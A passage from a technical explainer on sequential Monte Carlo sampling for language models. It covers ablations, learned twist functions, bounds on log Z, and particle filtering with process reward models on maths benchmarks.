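| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
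| Grammar, weight correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Grammar, weight correction, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Grammar, expensive potential | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Grammar, expensive potential, weight correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All of these with resampling (full SMC) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Full SMC has the highest score in every column, but the components that contribute most differ by task. The grammar mask alone adds 0.02 to 0.06. Weight correction adds just under 0.04 for SQL, with or without the column check, and about the same for molecules without the expensive potential. It makes no significant difference to goal inference. The expensive potentials raise the scores of masked samples by 0.2 for molecules and goal inference, but by only 0.02 for SQL.

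Resampling barely changes the SQL scores. With and without it, they are 0.596 and 0.597 for the grammar alone, and 0.620 and 0.618 with the column check. This is probably because few queries fail the column check, so the weights differ little. For molecules, resampling helps only with the compute-intensive potential. This makes sense because resampling can favor good partial outputs only if their weights already differ from those of bad ones.

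The data-science task has no grammar, so L is always 1, and a finished program has a weight of 1 if it ran and 0 if it crashed. The method without resampling therefore writes ten programs and discards the ones that crash. This filtering accounts for more than two-thirds of SMC's gain over the base model. SMC adds the rest by replacing crashed programs with copies of working ones while there are still lines to write. The 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.31 to 0.39 without resampling, 0.36 to 0.45 for SMC).

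SMC also needs fewer particles than importance sampling. With 5 particles, it matched or beat importance sampling with 50 on molecules, SQL and data science (using an 8-billion-parameter model for data science). With 10, it did slightly better than importance sampling with 50 on goal inference.

Full SMC can also make up for a smaller model, though how much depends on the task. With it, a one-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.517 on molecules, while the unaided model eight times its size scored 0.132. On SQL, where a column check can't help the model understand the question, the smaller model scored 0.348, below the larger model's 0.531.

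In a side experiment on SQL, Loula and colleagues compared ordinary resampling with a scheme from Lew and colleagues that never picks the same candidate twice. Ordinary resampling scored 0.620 and the other scheme scored 0.607, with overlapping intervals. SQL is a poor task for comparing them because ordinary resampling has no effect there.

### How much of the answer is in the check

The base model's score of 0.213 on data science comes from single attempts, without running the code. Full SMC uses ten particles and runs them on a test case, so part of its advantage comes from access to the test. The test case comes from the prompt, and the potential depends only on whether the program crashes, not on its output. A program that inverts the wrong column of a table keeps its full weight as long as it runs. Using the test case is fair, since a programmer would often have one, but the gain is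 little evidence of how SMC would perform on tasks with nothing to run.

In the "goal inference" task, the prompt states the full goal in English, and the model only has to translate it into the planning language. The model doesn't have to work out what someone wants from what they do, although the name suggests otherwise.

The expensive potential for this task also uses information from the answer. Loula and colleagues used a planning program to find a sequence of moves that achieves the correct goal. As the model writes its translation, the potential simulates those moves and tests whether the conditions written so far hold at the end. If the description puts block 2 on block 1 and the model writes the reverse, the particle's weight drops to zero. A translation that leaves out a condition still passes, so the potential doesn't reveal the whole answer. But outside a benchmark, someone who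 needs the goal translated would rarely already have a correct plan for it.

This has little effect on the headline result. With resampling, the grammar alone scores 0.401, and adding the plan raises the score only to 0.419, a difference well within the margin of error. Without resampling, adding the plan raises the score much more, from 0.083 to 0.257.

### Does closer sampling explain the scores?

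Loula and colleagues argue that SMC does better because its samples are closer to the target distribution. To test this, they ran each method 100 times on one problem of median difficulty from each domain and compared the mean of log Ẑ, the measure Lew and colleagues had used for prompt intersection. With pass-or-fail potentials, a run in which every particle fails has an Ẑ of zero and a logarithm of minus infinity. Loula and colleagues therefore repeated each run until it succeeded and subtracted a penalty based on how often the first try failed.

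Samples from masking without weight correction were significantly further from the target than samples from the corrected methods. Resampling brought the samples significantly closer in data science and goal inference, but made no significant difference for SQL or molecules. The SQL result fits the accuracy scores, which resampling didn't change either.

The molecule result does not fit so well. Resampling raised drug-likeness from 0.404 to 0.577, its largest gain among the methods with an expensive potential, although the measured distance to the target hardly changed. The gap persists at 50 particles, where importance sampling scores 0.389 and SMC 0.569, with narrow intervals around both. The two methods have the same target, so their scores must converge as particles are added, and at least one method is still far from the target at 50. One problem per domain is not enough to tell which.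 SMC may also score well on molecules partly because of how it misses the target.

Goal inference with the grammar alone raises the same question. Going from 5 to 50 particles lowers importance sampling's score from 0.106 to 0.069 and raises SMC's from 0.310 to 0.595. Here the problem more likely lies with importance sampling, because SMC did better on the distance test in this domain, at least for the version with the plan.

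In a second test, Loula and colleagues checked whether answers with more weight are more often right. They grouped outputs that mean the same thing, added up the weight of each group, and computed the correlation between this total and the score.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, weight correction | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| With expensive potential | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
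| With expensive potential and resampling | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The correlations rise with the scores, which supports the view that the weights carry useful information about uncertainty. For goal inference, part of the correlation is built in because the potential gives zero weight to translations that contradict the correct plan. The data-science figure shows that a crash test provides little information about correctness. For SQL, the weights are informative even without the column check, so most of the information must come from the base model's probabilities.

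### The cost of checks and particles

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which is slow unless the constraint has a special form such as a grammar. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid most of these checks by drawing a token from the base model and checking only that one. If it fails, their algorithm excludes it and draws again from the remaining tokens. The first token to pass has exactly the same distribution as a token drawn with a full mask.

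This leaves L unknown, because the algorithm never looks at most of the vocabulary. To estimate it, the algorithm continues until a second token passes (which may be the same one again) and computes

L̂ = (1 − ψ)/(n + 1),

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures in both rounds. Suppose there is one forbidden token with probability 0.6, and the permitted tokens share the other 0.4. The forbidden token comes up first 60% of the time, which gives an estimate of (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. It comes up only in the second round 24% of the time, for an estimate of 0.5, and not at all 16% of the time, for an estimate of 1. The average is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.4, which is the true value of L. Single estimates can be far off, but SMC remains valid if it uses unbiased estimates in place of the exact weights.

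The number of checks depends on how much probability the base model gives to forbidden tokens. Suppose the permitted tokens together have probability 0.5, one forbidden token has 0.4, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1. The algorithm then needs about three checks on average, while a full mask needs more than 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues report that the savings are typically several orders of magnitude, and larger for better models, which sample forbidden tokens less often.

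Running the language model on many particles also takes extra time, but the time often grows more slowly than the number of particles. A graphics processor generating one text spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, and one load can serve many particles. Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the processor's spare capacity to speed up generation.

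The method builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model writes several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first rejected one and discards the rest. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, but every rejection wastes part of a draft. In the SMC version, the small model writes K tokens for each particle, and the sampler rejects none of them outright. It multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of the large model's probability for those tokens to the small model's, and the large model adds one more token. Resampling then tends to remove drafts with low probability under the large model. The method uses no potential, and its target is the large model's distribution.

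The method adds K + 1 tokens to each particle in every round, whereas speculative decoding may add fewer. But the method's output only approximates the target distribution, which speculative decoding matches exactly. Using a 1-billion-parameter draft model with a 70-billion-parameter large model, Emara and colleagues generated text 5.2 times as fast as with the large model alone, and 2.36 times as fast as with an optimized form of speculative decoding. Accuracy on reasoning, instruction-following and coding benchmarks stayed within 3% of the large model's.

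Their analysis also shows that extra particles add almost no time when the machine has few users. In each round, the large model must process K + 1 tokens per particle for every user. The time per round stays about the same until the total reaches a limit set by the hardware, which is 295 tokens in their example. Beyond that limit, the time grows in proportion to the number of particles. With drafts of 16 tokens, a single user could have 17 particles without exceeding the limit, but 17 simultaneous users could have only one each.

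### Checks written by a model

In the DisCIPL system, a planner model writes the potentials for a small follower model. Grand and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark of sentences with constraints such as an exact length or required words in fixed positions. With 32 particles, the one-billion-parameter follower satisfied the constraints 81% of the time with SMC and 87% with importance sampling, compared with 4% on its own. GPT-4o, the planner, satisfied them 24% of the time when prompted to write the sentences itself, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so 95% of the time.

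The valid sentences were less fluent than the follower's own, which were mostly invalid. A judge model rated the follower's sentences 9.0 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 5.7 for SMC and 5.3 for importance sampling. The programs often guarantee the constraint by construction, so the weights mainly measure how natural a sentence is, and resampling improves fluency more than validity.

When sentences had to include certain words, using more than eight particles lowered the success rate. The program resampled after every word, using weights from a prompt that asked only for a sensible sentence. The required words were improbable under that prompt, so a particle lost weight as soon as it used one, and resampling tended to replace it with particles that had not yet used one. Longer steps, each ending with a required word, would avoid the problem, but the planner usually wrote word-by-word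 programs even when Grand and colleagues showed it an expert's version.

Some constraints can't be checked exactly. English has no simple grammar that a program could use to verify a sentence's structure, so Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, trained a model to tag each word with its place in the structure. Their potential is the probability that this tagger gives to the requested structure. With GPT-2 as the base model, SMC raised the match between requested and actual structure from about 12 to 94 out of 100. The tagger's mistakes become part of the target distribution, which can't happen with a correct SQL grammar.

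*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* combines a rough check during generation with a strict one at the end. Its system makes a small model use a particular construction when talking with a language learner, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. While a reply is unfinished, a simple text search lowers the weight of particles that have not yet used "enjoy". A parser then rejects the finished reply if the -ing verb doesn't belong to "enjoy". With five handwritten checks and detailed prompts, using eight particles instead of one raised the success rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 58% to 98%. The best earlier result, from a model 140 times larger, was 96%. With 32 particles, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 60 words a minute, while learners typically read 70 to 90.

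The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write checks for all 1,222 skills in a standard inventory of English grammar. All but four were usable after a script fixed common coding errors. With these checks and 16 particles, the 8-billion-parameter model produced the right construction 89% of the time for skills at the easiest level and 75% at the hardest. GPT-5.4, when asked directly, succeeded about 95% of the time at both levels.

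A separate language model graded these replies from the official description of each skill, so a reply could pass its own check and still fail the evaluation. For the handwritten checks, a second grader agreed with the first 94.5% of the time. Some descriptions leave room for disagreement. For example, one skill is using "but" to add an unexpected contrast. A parser can find the word, but evaluators may differ over whether the contrast is unexpected.

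## Learned predictions of the final score

A compiler can reject a half-written program, but many scores mean little until the text is complete. For example, a review that starts with praise can end with "until it broke." In 2024, Zhao and colleagues applied twisted SMC, a statistical method for such cases, to language models. A neural network called the twist function learns to predict from an unfinished text how high the finished text will score. SMC uses these predictions as its intermediate scores.

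### A review that turns at the end

Suppose we want to generate one-star reviews, and Φ is the probability a classifier assigns to "one star" given the whole review. The prompt is "I bought this", and to keep the arithmetic short, we assume the base model can generate only four reviews.

| Opening | Probability | Ending | Probability after that opening | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and loved it" | 0.8 | (stops there) | 0.9 | 0.02 |
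| "and loved it" | 0.8 | "until it broke" | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| "in May and it" | 0.2 | "still works" | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| "in May and it" | 0.2 | "died in June" | 0.5 | 0.76 |

Each opening should be scored by the average final score over its possible endings. This is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.1 for the first opening and 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.4 for the second. Running the classifier on the openings alone would be misleading, because it might give 0.01 to "I bought this and loved it", although one in ten of these reviews ends with a broken product. The base model writes the first opening four times as often, but multiplying each opening's probability by its average score gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so each should make up half of the target distribution.

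The same calculation works for any text. Let h be an unfinished text and r a possible rest of it. Adding up the target probabilities of all finished texts that begin with h gives

g(h) = Σ p(h) p(r | h) Φ(hr) / Z = p(h) ψ*(h) / Z, where ψ*(h) = Σ p(r | h) Φ(hr).

The function ψ* is the optimal twist, the average final score of the texts the base model would write from h. If the unfinished particles follow p(h)ψ*(h), they already have the right mix of openings, at every length. The optimal twist also obeys a recursion over the possible next tokens y:

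ψ*(h) = Σ p(y | h) ψ*(hy).

The current prediction is the average of the predictions one token later. For the empty text, the prediction equals Z, which is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 in the example.

Computing ψ* exactly would require the same intractable sum over continuations as sampling directly from g, so Zhao and colleagues train a network ψ to approximate ψ*.

### Weights and proposals built from twists

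A learned twist takes the place of the partial-text score in the incremental weight:

[p(y | h) / q(y | h)] × [ψ(hy) / ψ(h)].

At the last token, the true score Φ(hy) replaces the predicted score ψ(hy). If the base model proposes the tokens, a particle gains weight whenever its newest token raises the predicted score.

The twists can also help choose the tokens. The twist-induced proposal multiplies each next-token probability by the twist of the resulting text and rescales:

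q(y | h) = p(y | h) ψ(hy) / Σ p(v | h) ψ(hv),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other proposal gives the one-step weights a lower variance. Putting it into the weight formula leaves

Σ p(v | h) ψ(hv) / ψ(h),

which is the same whichever token the sampler draws. Grammar masking is a special case in which ψ is 1 for permitted texts and 0 for forbidden ones, and the weight is then the familiar L(h). With optimal twists, the recursion makes the numerator equal to the denominator. So if particles end up with different weights before the last token, the network's predictions at successive tokens don't agree with one another.

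In the review example, this proposal picks the two openings equally often. After "and loved it", it continues with "until it broke" 82% of the time, compared with 10% for the base model. Every finished particle has a weight of exactly 0.16, so there is no weight imbalance for resampling to correct.

The proposal needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary. The network can output them all in one pass, just as a language model outputs its next-token probabilities. The last token is harder because the classifier would have to read a separate finished review for every candidate. Zhao and colleagues use a learned approximation to pick that token, then correct the particle's weight with the true score of the one review it contains.

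### What a bad twist costs

Suppose the sampler uses the classifier's scores for the unfinished openings as twists, 0.01 for "and loved it" and, say, 0.25 for "in May and it". The base model proposes ten particles, which split as expected into eight of the first kind and two of the second. The first kind has a total weight of 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, and the second has 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Resampling therefore leaves about one "loved it" particle out of ten, when it should leave five.

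The last step corrects the error on average. It weights each particle by Φ divided by the twist. A "loved it" particle gets a weight of 82 if its review ends with "until it broke" and 2 if it stops, for an average of 10. An "in May" particle gets an average weight of 1.6. About 14% of the particles are "loved it" particles and 86% are "in May" particles, so the two openings contribute 0.14 × 10 and 0.86 × 1.6, which are both about 1.4. Each opening therefore has half of the expected weight, which matches the target.

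A single run can still be far off. If one "loved it" particle survives, its weight is 82 one time in ten, which is about 85% of the total. Otherwise its weight is 2, or about 12% of the total. More particles would bring the share close to half, and better twists would do the same with much less computation.

Twists don't change the final target because, like any intermediate scores, they cancel along each text. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) prove the same in *LatticeSMC* for generators that produce music or dance in chunks. They describe the effect of inaccurate scores as higher variance but "never a wrong target". The one exception is still a score of zero for an opening that could end well.

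### Learning by contrast

Zhao and colleagues' training method is called contrastive twist learning. Let π(h) be the distribution of unfinished texts that the current twists imply, proportional to p(h)ψ(h). Training reduces the KL divergence of π from the target, KL(g ‖ π), at every length. For each length, the update to the network's parameters follows

E_g[∇ log ψ(h)] − E_π[∇ log ψ(h)].

The first term raises the twist on openings of texts from the target, and the second lowers it on openings that are likely under the current twists. The terms cancel when the two distributions of openings agree.

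Suppose the network starts with a twist of 1 for both review openings. Then π is the base model's 80/20 split, while the target is 50/50. The update lowers log ψ for the first opening, in proportion to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and raises it by the same amount for the second. It stops once the second twist is four times the first. Twists of 1 and 4 work as well as 0.1 and 0.4, since a constant factor at a given length doesn't change the relative weights.

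Training requires samples from the target, which the method is itself supposed to produce. If exact samples are available, the algorithm cuts each one at every length to get examples of good openings. Otherwise, it generates a batch of complete texts with the current twists and weights them by their true scores. The samples improve as the twists do. Training can start slowly when the score is pass-or-fail and almost every text fails, because until one passes, all the weights are zero and the network has nothing to learn from.

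The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because KL(g ‖ π) is large when π gives little probability to openings that are common in the target. Training therefore tends to keep too many kinds of opening, which is the safer mistake because SMC cannot recover a particle dropped early.

Zhao and colleagues compared three other ways to train twists. One, borrowed from reinforcement learning, penalizes violations of the recursion. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish openings of target texts from openings of base-model texts. FUDGE completes each opening with the base model and trains the network to predict whether the completed text will have the desired property.

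### The link to value functions

A prediction of future reward from the current state is what reinforcement learning calls a value function. In the usual setup for language models, training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r(x)] − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p),

where r is the reward and β sets how much it counts against staying close to the base model. The best possible q is the target g with Φ(x) = exp(βr(x)). The matching "soft" value of an unfinished text is (1/β) log ψ*(h). Reinforcement learning often trains a policy, which acts, together with a critic, which predicts reward. In twisted SMC the proposal takes the place of the policy and the twist function that of the critic.

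The soft value of an opening can be higher than its average reward. With β = 1, an opening that always earns a reward of 1 has a soft value of 1. An opening that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average reward, but its soft value is log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43. The value is higher because the target favors the good endings over the bad ones. A network trained to predict average reward would undervalue such openings and, if used as a twist, would waste particles.

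PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for training on human feedback, adjusts the policy q, which amounts to minimizing KL(q ‖ g), where g is the target distribution. This objective penalizes q for producing texts that are rare under g, but penalizes it little for leaving out some kinds of text altogether. Twisted SMC can leave the base model unchanged and use extra computation at sampling time to correct its outputs.

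### Bounding log Z from both sides

We can use the mean of log Ẑ to rank two samplers with the same target, but we cannot use it to tell how good either one is, because log Z is unknown and a low mean could come from a poor sampler or a small Z. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound on log Z.

It uses the imaginary "ideal run" from the earlier argument, in which one slot holds an exact draw from the target. The probability of a real run divided by that of the ideal run is Z/Ẑ. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real runs gave the lower bound. Averaging the logarithm of the inverse ratio over ideal runs gives another KL divergence, which cannot be negative either. Together,

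E_real[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z ≤ E_ideal[log Ẑ].

To produce an ideal run, the algorithm places an exact target sample among the particles, keeps at least one copy of it at each resampling, and otherwise runs as usual. The gap between the bounds limits the sum of the KL divergences between the output and the target in both directions, so if the bounds nearly meet, the output must be close to the target. In the earlier A/B example with ten masked draws, the bounds are −1.43 and −1.27, on either side of the true value of −1.35.

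That example also shows why the planted sample must be exact. One run in nine contains no B-particle, and nothing in such a run shows that B is missing. An exact sample is a B 69% of the time, so planting one usually exposes the gap. A sample from the sampler's own output would tend to come from the part of the target that the sampler already covers. The supposed upper bound could then fall below log Z, and the two averages could be close to the same wrong value.

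Exact samples are sometimes easy to get. If Φ is a probability, one can keep each base-model text x with probability Φ(x) and discard the rest. Collecting 2,000 samples this way took Zhao and colleagues less than an hour for their reviews but several hours for another task. Exact samples for filling gaps in a text take less computation. The base model generates 25 tokens, and the last ten become the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the posterior for that ending, because the model generated the two parts together. This method works for any model that can simulate its own evidence, but it gives exact samples only for that simulated evidence, not for observations from elsewhere.

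### Results on small models

Once the bounds on log Z are tight, we can estimate both KL divergences between a proposal q and the target g. Zhao and colleagues did this for single draws from the proposal, without resampling. Their comparison included PPO and DPG (distributional policy gradient), two methods that train the proposal directly. PPO minimizes KL(q ‖ g) and DPG minimizes KL(g ‖ q).

For the review task, GPT-2 Medium wrote ten tokens after "I bought this". The potential was the one-star probability from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the twist was a small network on top of the frozen base model. For infilling, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories wrote 15 tokens to fit a given ten-token ending. Lower numbers are better.

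| Method | Reviews, KL(q ‖ g) | Reviews, KL(g ‖ q) | Infilling, KL(q ‖ g) | Infilling, KL(g ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Recursion-based twists | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

For reviews, contrastive twists came closest to the target, as measured by KL divergence in both directions. PPO's results varied considerably between training runs, with 95% intervals of ±0.31 and ±0.20, but they stayed above the contrastive figures. Chatterjee and Diaconis's exp(D) rule, applied to KL(g ‖ q), gives 1.6 samples for contrastive twists and 2.4 for PPO, so a handful of particles would be enough with either method.

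Infilling is much harder. By the same rule, it would take about 130 samples with DPG and 7,000 with contrastive twists. These figures are rough because the divergences are averages over 2,000 different endings. For an ending that began "others and make them feel safe," DPG generated "Mia loved to help", which fits. The contrastive proposal stopped at "Mia liked to", which leaves out the verb needed after "to".

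DPG probably did best on infilling because exact training samples are easy to get there and DPG needs nothing else, whereas contrastive learning still has to approximate its second term, the average over π. A side experiment on the reviews supports this explanation. With approximate training samples, contrastive twists reached a KL(g ‖ q) of 0.60, against 0.68 for SIXO and 0.69 for DPG. With the same number of exact samples, contrastive twists reached 0.64, SIXO 0.60 and DPG 0.58. Contrastive learning therefore seems to be better at handling approximate samples, which are the usual case.

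In a separate test where the desired outputs were very rare, sampling from the base model and reweighting generally found none, while the twist-induced proposal came close to the target with relatively few particles.

All of these experiments used short texts from models that were small even in 2024. The twist network for the reviews required little computation beyond that of the base model, but the infilling task needed a separate network as large as the base model, which roughly doubled the computation for each pass.

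### The classifier defines the target

A KL divergence of 0.47 means that the proposal is close to g, the base model's distribution over text reweighted by one classifier. Suppose that classifier misclassified sarcastic complaints, such as "Great, another charger that lasts a week", as praise. The target would then contain too few of them, and so would the output of a perfect sampler. The bounds on log Z would not reveal the error, because rejection sampling uses the same classifier to produce its "exact" samples. The twists would also learn the error, since they predict the classifier's output rather than the reviewer's opinion.

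Researchers can compare the classifier's output on real reviews with the stars the buyers gave. A generated review has no buyer and so no true rating. The nearest substitute is the rating human readers would guess, and readers may disagree.

Raising the score to a power makes it easier to see what kind of text the classifier scores highly. Zhao and colleagues also sampled reviews for each star rating with Φ set to the classifier's probability raised to the power of 100. A review that the classifier scores at 0.99 then has about 14,000 times the potential of one it scores at 0.90. The three-star sample includes the words "I'm giving 3 stars", and the four-star sample includes "Only reason I gave it 4 stars". Stating the rating is an effective way to raise the score, but most people's three-star reviews probably don't read like that.

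The same applies if Φ is a model's rating of how well a reply shows understanding of someone's feelings. A twist function could predict that rating almost perfectly from the first few words, and the bounds could meet, even if nobody knows whether the rating is accurate.

### Work since 2024

Later studies have mostly looked at where learned twists fail. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied a target so unlike the base model that rejection sampling kept only 0.06% of texts. Contrastive learning worked poorly there, at least with a small twist network. A larger network might predict better, but the sampler would have to run it at every token. They instead fine-tune the base model on the SMC samples, train new twists for the changed model, and repeat. The weights correct for the change in the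 base model, so the target stays the same. Two rounds lowered KL(g ‖ q) from 7.97 to 7.02, with nearly all of the drop in the first round. By the exp(D) rule, a KL of 7.02 still requires more than 1,000 samples, even though the base model was small, with 33 million parameters.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses the contrastive loss to train a proposal instead of a separate twist. Its fine-tuning method uses this proposal to find the outputs that a reward model scores lowest, then makes the language model less likely to write them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely samples these outputs once they have become uncommon, so it stops reducing their probability directly. The paper's method needs about twice as much computation per training step. Here, too, what counts as undesirable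 depends on the reward model's scores.

Contrastive learning also works for discrete diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, report that their twist adds less than 5% to the computation of a pass through the base model. They tested it on diffusion language models and on DNA and protein design, and it did better than twists trained by regression on base-model samples. They attribute this to the regression data, which contains few of the texts that matter most under the target. Diffusion also has a practical advantage, because the algorithm can mask one good finished sample again in many ways and reuse it for many updates.

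A twist can also predict scores accurately and still be useless for resampling. Some prompts lead to high scores whatever the model writes, and a network can predict well across prompts just by recognizing them. Resampling compares particles that share a prompt, so recognizing the prompt doesn't help choose between them. Wang and colleagues argue that a predictor should be judged by how well it ranks the candidates within one such set, and that the learned predictors they tried did poorly at this. On a reward for repeating dance movements, SMC with a learned twist scored 0.871. Their own version, which has no learned twist and applies the reward to the finished chunks, scored 0.924, and a form of best-of-n that draws one of the finished dances by weight scored 0.895. Anyone training a twist for text could check how well it ranks particles that share a prompt before using it.

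For larger language models, some researchers estimate the future score by generating continuations instead of using a learned twist. *Sampling for Quality* does this for three models with 7 billion parameters and uses the estimates to accept or reject changes to the particles after resampling. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points over SMC with the same reward model and no lookahead. However, the sampler must generate the continuations for every estimate, whereas a trained network makes its prediction in one pass.

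Learned twists are still far from standard. *When are likely answers right?* (June 2026) listed learning them as a direction for future work on language model sampling. The main exception is mathematics, where an answer key can supply the final score. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) learned its guidance for each step of a solution without human supervision.

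## Mathematics with a model that scores each step

Zhao and colleagues had to train a new twist function for each target. In mathematics, researchers can avoid this training because several groups have released process reward models, which are networks that grade a solution step by step. They take a problem and a partial solution and return a score between 0 and 1. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) used one of these models to weight particles and did no training themselves.

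The score's meaning depends on the labels used to train the network. Some labels are judgments by people or other models of whether each step is right or wrong. Others are Monte Carlo estimates of how likely the solution is to reach the known answer from a given step. To make one, a program cuts the solution off after that step, has a language model finish it, say, eight times, and counts how many attempts reach the answer. If six do, the label is 0.75. The scorer that Puri and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, was trained on a mixture of both kinds of label.

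### Acceptance as an observation

A state-space model describes a hidden state that changes over time and the noisy observations it gives off, such as a ship's position and its GPS readings. For Puri and colleagues, the states are the reasoning steps x₁, …, x_T, and the base model supplies the probability of each next step. The observation at step t is 1 if the steps so far are acceptable and 0 otherwise. The process reward model's score r̂ₜ serves as the probability of a 1. Conditioning on acceptance at every step gives the target

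g(x) ∝ p(x) × r̂₁ × r̂₂ × … × r̂_T.

The algorithm is the usual SMC loop with one reasoning step per round. In each round, the base model proposes the next step, the scorer rates each partial solution, and the algorithm resamples. In the main experiments, the same scorer also rates the finished solutions, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer.

*Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning*, by co-author Xu, compares this to tracking a ship in fog. In Xu's simulation, the sensor readings were off by 0.76 on average, while a particle filter using the same readings was off by only 0.46. A filter can be more accurate than its sensor because each reading has a new random error, so the errors partly cancel. The errors of a process reward model are different, although Xu writes that the parallel "holds precisely". The model normally gives the same text the same score every time, and if it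 misjudges the first step, that step is still in its input when it scores each longer version of the solution. The method also has no counterpart to the incoming sensor readings, since the user sets every observation to "accepted" in advance.

### Likelihoods or a softmax

The algorithm puts the scores through a softmax, which makes each particle's chance of being selected proportional to e raised to its score. If two partial solutions score 0.9 and 0.1, the odds favor the first by e^0.9/e^0.1 = e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. If the scores are likelihoods, the odds should be 9 to 1. Even the highest and lowest possible scores, 1 and 0, give odds of only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

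The June 2025 revision of the paper uses both rules. It multiplies weights by scores, as Bayes' rule requires, and then resamples with a softmax of the result. Xu's article, published after NeurIPS accepted the paper, still describes softmax resampling, as does the same group's follow-up, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The follow-up defines the score as an approximate probability of correctness but then treats it as a log-likelihood. The same number can't be both, because a probability of 0.9 has a logarithm of about −0.11.

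A softmax is a legitimate choice if the target is the reward-tilted distribution that reinforcement learning aims for, rather than the posterior given acceptance. Weights of e^r̂ correspond to the reward-tilted distribution with β = 1. This distribution relies less on the scorer than the posterior does, which may be an advantage if the scorer is unreliable. Puri and colleagues' ablations vary the scorer, the way of combining scores and the sampling temperature, but they don't compare the softmax with resampling in proportion to the scores.

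### Counting early scores again and again

A process reward model can return one score per step, but a sampler needs one number per particle. Puri and colleagues consider four ways to get it: multiplying the step scores, taking the lowest, taking the latest, or having the model give the whole partial solution a single score. On 100 problems, the fourth method, which they call model aggregation, improved the most as the number of particles grew.

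Whichever number it uses, the algorithm as printed in the June revision applies it at every step without dividing by the previous step's number, as a ratio of twists would require. The scores therefore multiply over the course of a solution. For example, suppose the base model is equally likely to write two ten-step solutions. The first scores 0.9 on each of the first nine steps and 0.2 on the last, where its answer is absurd. The second scores 0.5 on each of the first nine steps and 0.95 on the last.

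| Factor on the weight at each step | Odds under the resulting target |
|---|---|
| Score ÷ previous score | 4.75 to 1 for the slow starter |
| e^score ÷ e^previous score | 2.1 to 1 for the slow starter |
| Score | 42 to 1 for the early favorite |
| e^score, as in the printed algorithm | 17 to 1 for the early favorite |

The right factor depends on the labels. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and no division is needed. If the score predicts how the solution will end, as it does with Monte Carlo labels, each new score replaces the last, and only the final one should count. Model aggregation looks more like the second case, since each score covers everything written so far. The definition of the observations also supports this reading, because if the first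 ten steps are acceptable, so are the first nine, which means the ten observations are not independent evidence.

Multiplying the step scores before the softmax has the opposite problem. After twenty steps, a solution that scored 0.9 throughout has a product of 0.12, and one that scored 0.8 has a product of 0.01. Used directly as likelihoods, these products would favor the first solution by more than ten to one, but the softmax reduces the odds to 1.1 to 1, so resampling late in a long solution barely favors higher scores.

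### Small models against GPT-4o and o1-preview

Puri and colleagues' main tests used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Every method was allowed 32 solutions per problem, except the one that gives a single answer. The table gives the percentage correct on MATH500, with the number of AIME problems solved in parentheses.

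| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.4 (1) | 70.0 (3) | 79.6 (5) |
| Majority vote | 61.0 (2) | 79.6 (6) | 84.0 (4) |
| Weighted best-of-n | 69.2 (2) | 82.6 (4) | 83.0 (5) |
| Beam search | 76.2 (5) | 83.0 (4) | 86.9 (7) |
| DVTS (several beam searches in parallel) | 76.6 (4) | 82.8 (5) | 84.6 (6) |
| Particle filtering | 79.3 (6) | 84.6 (7) | 87.7 (10) |

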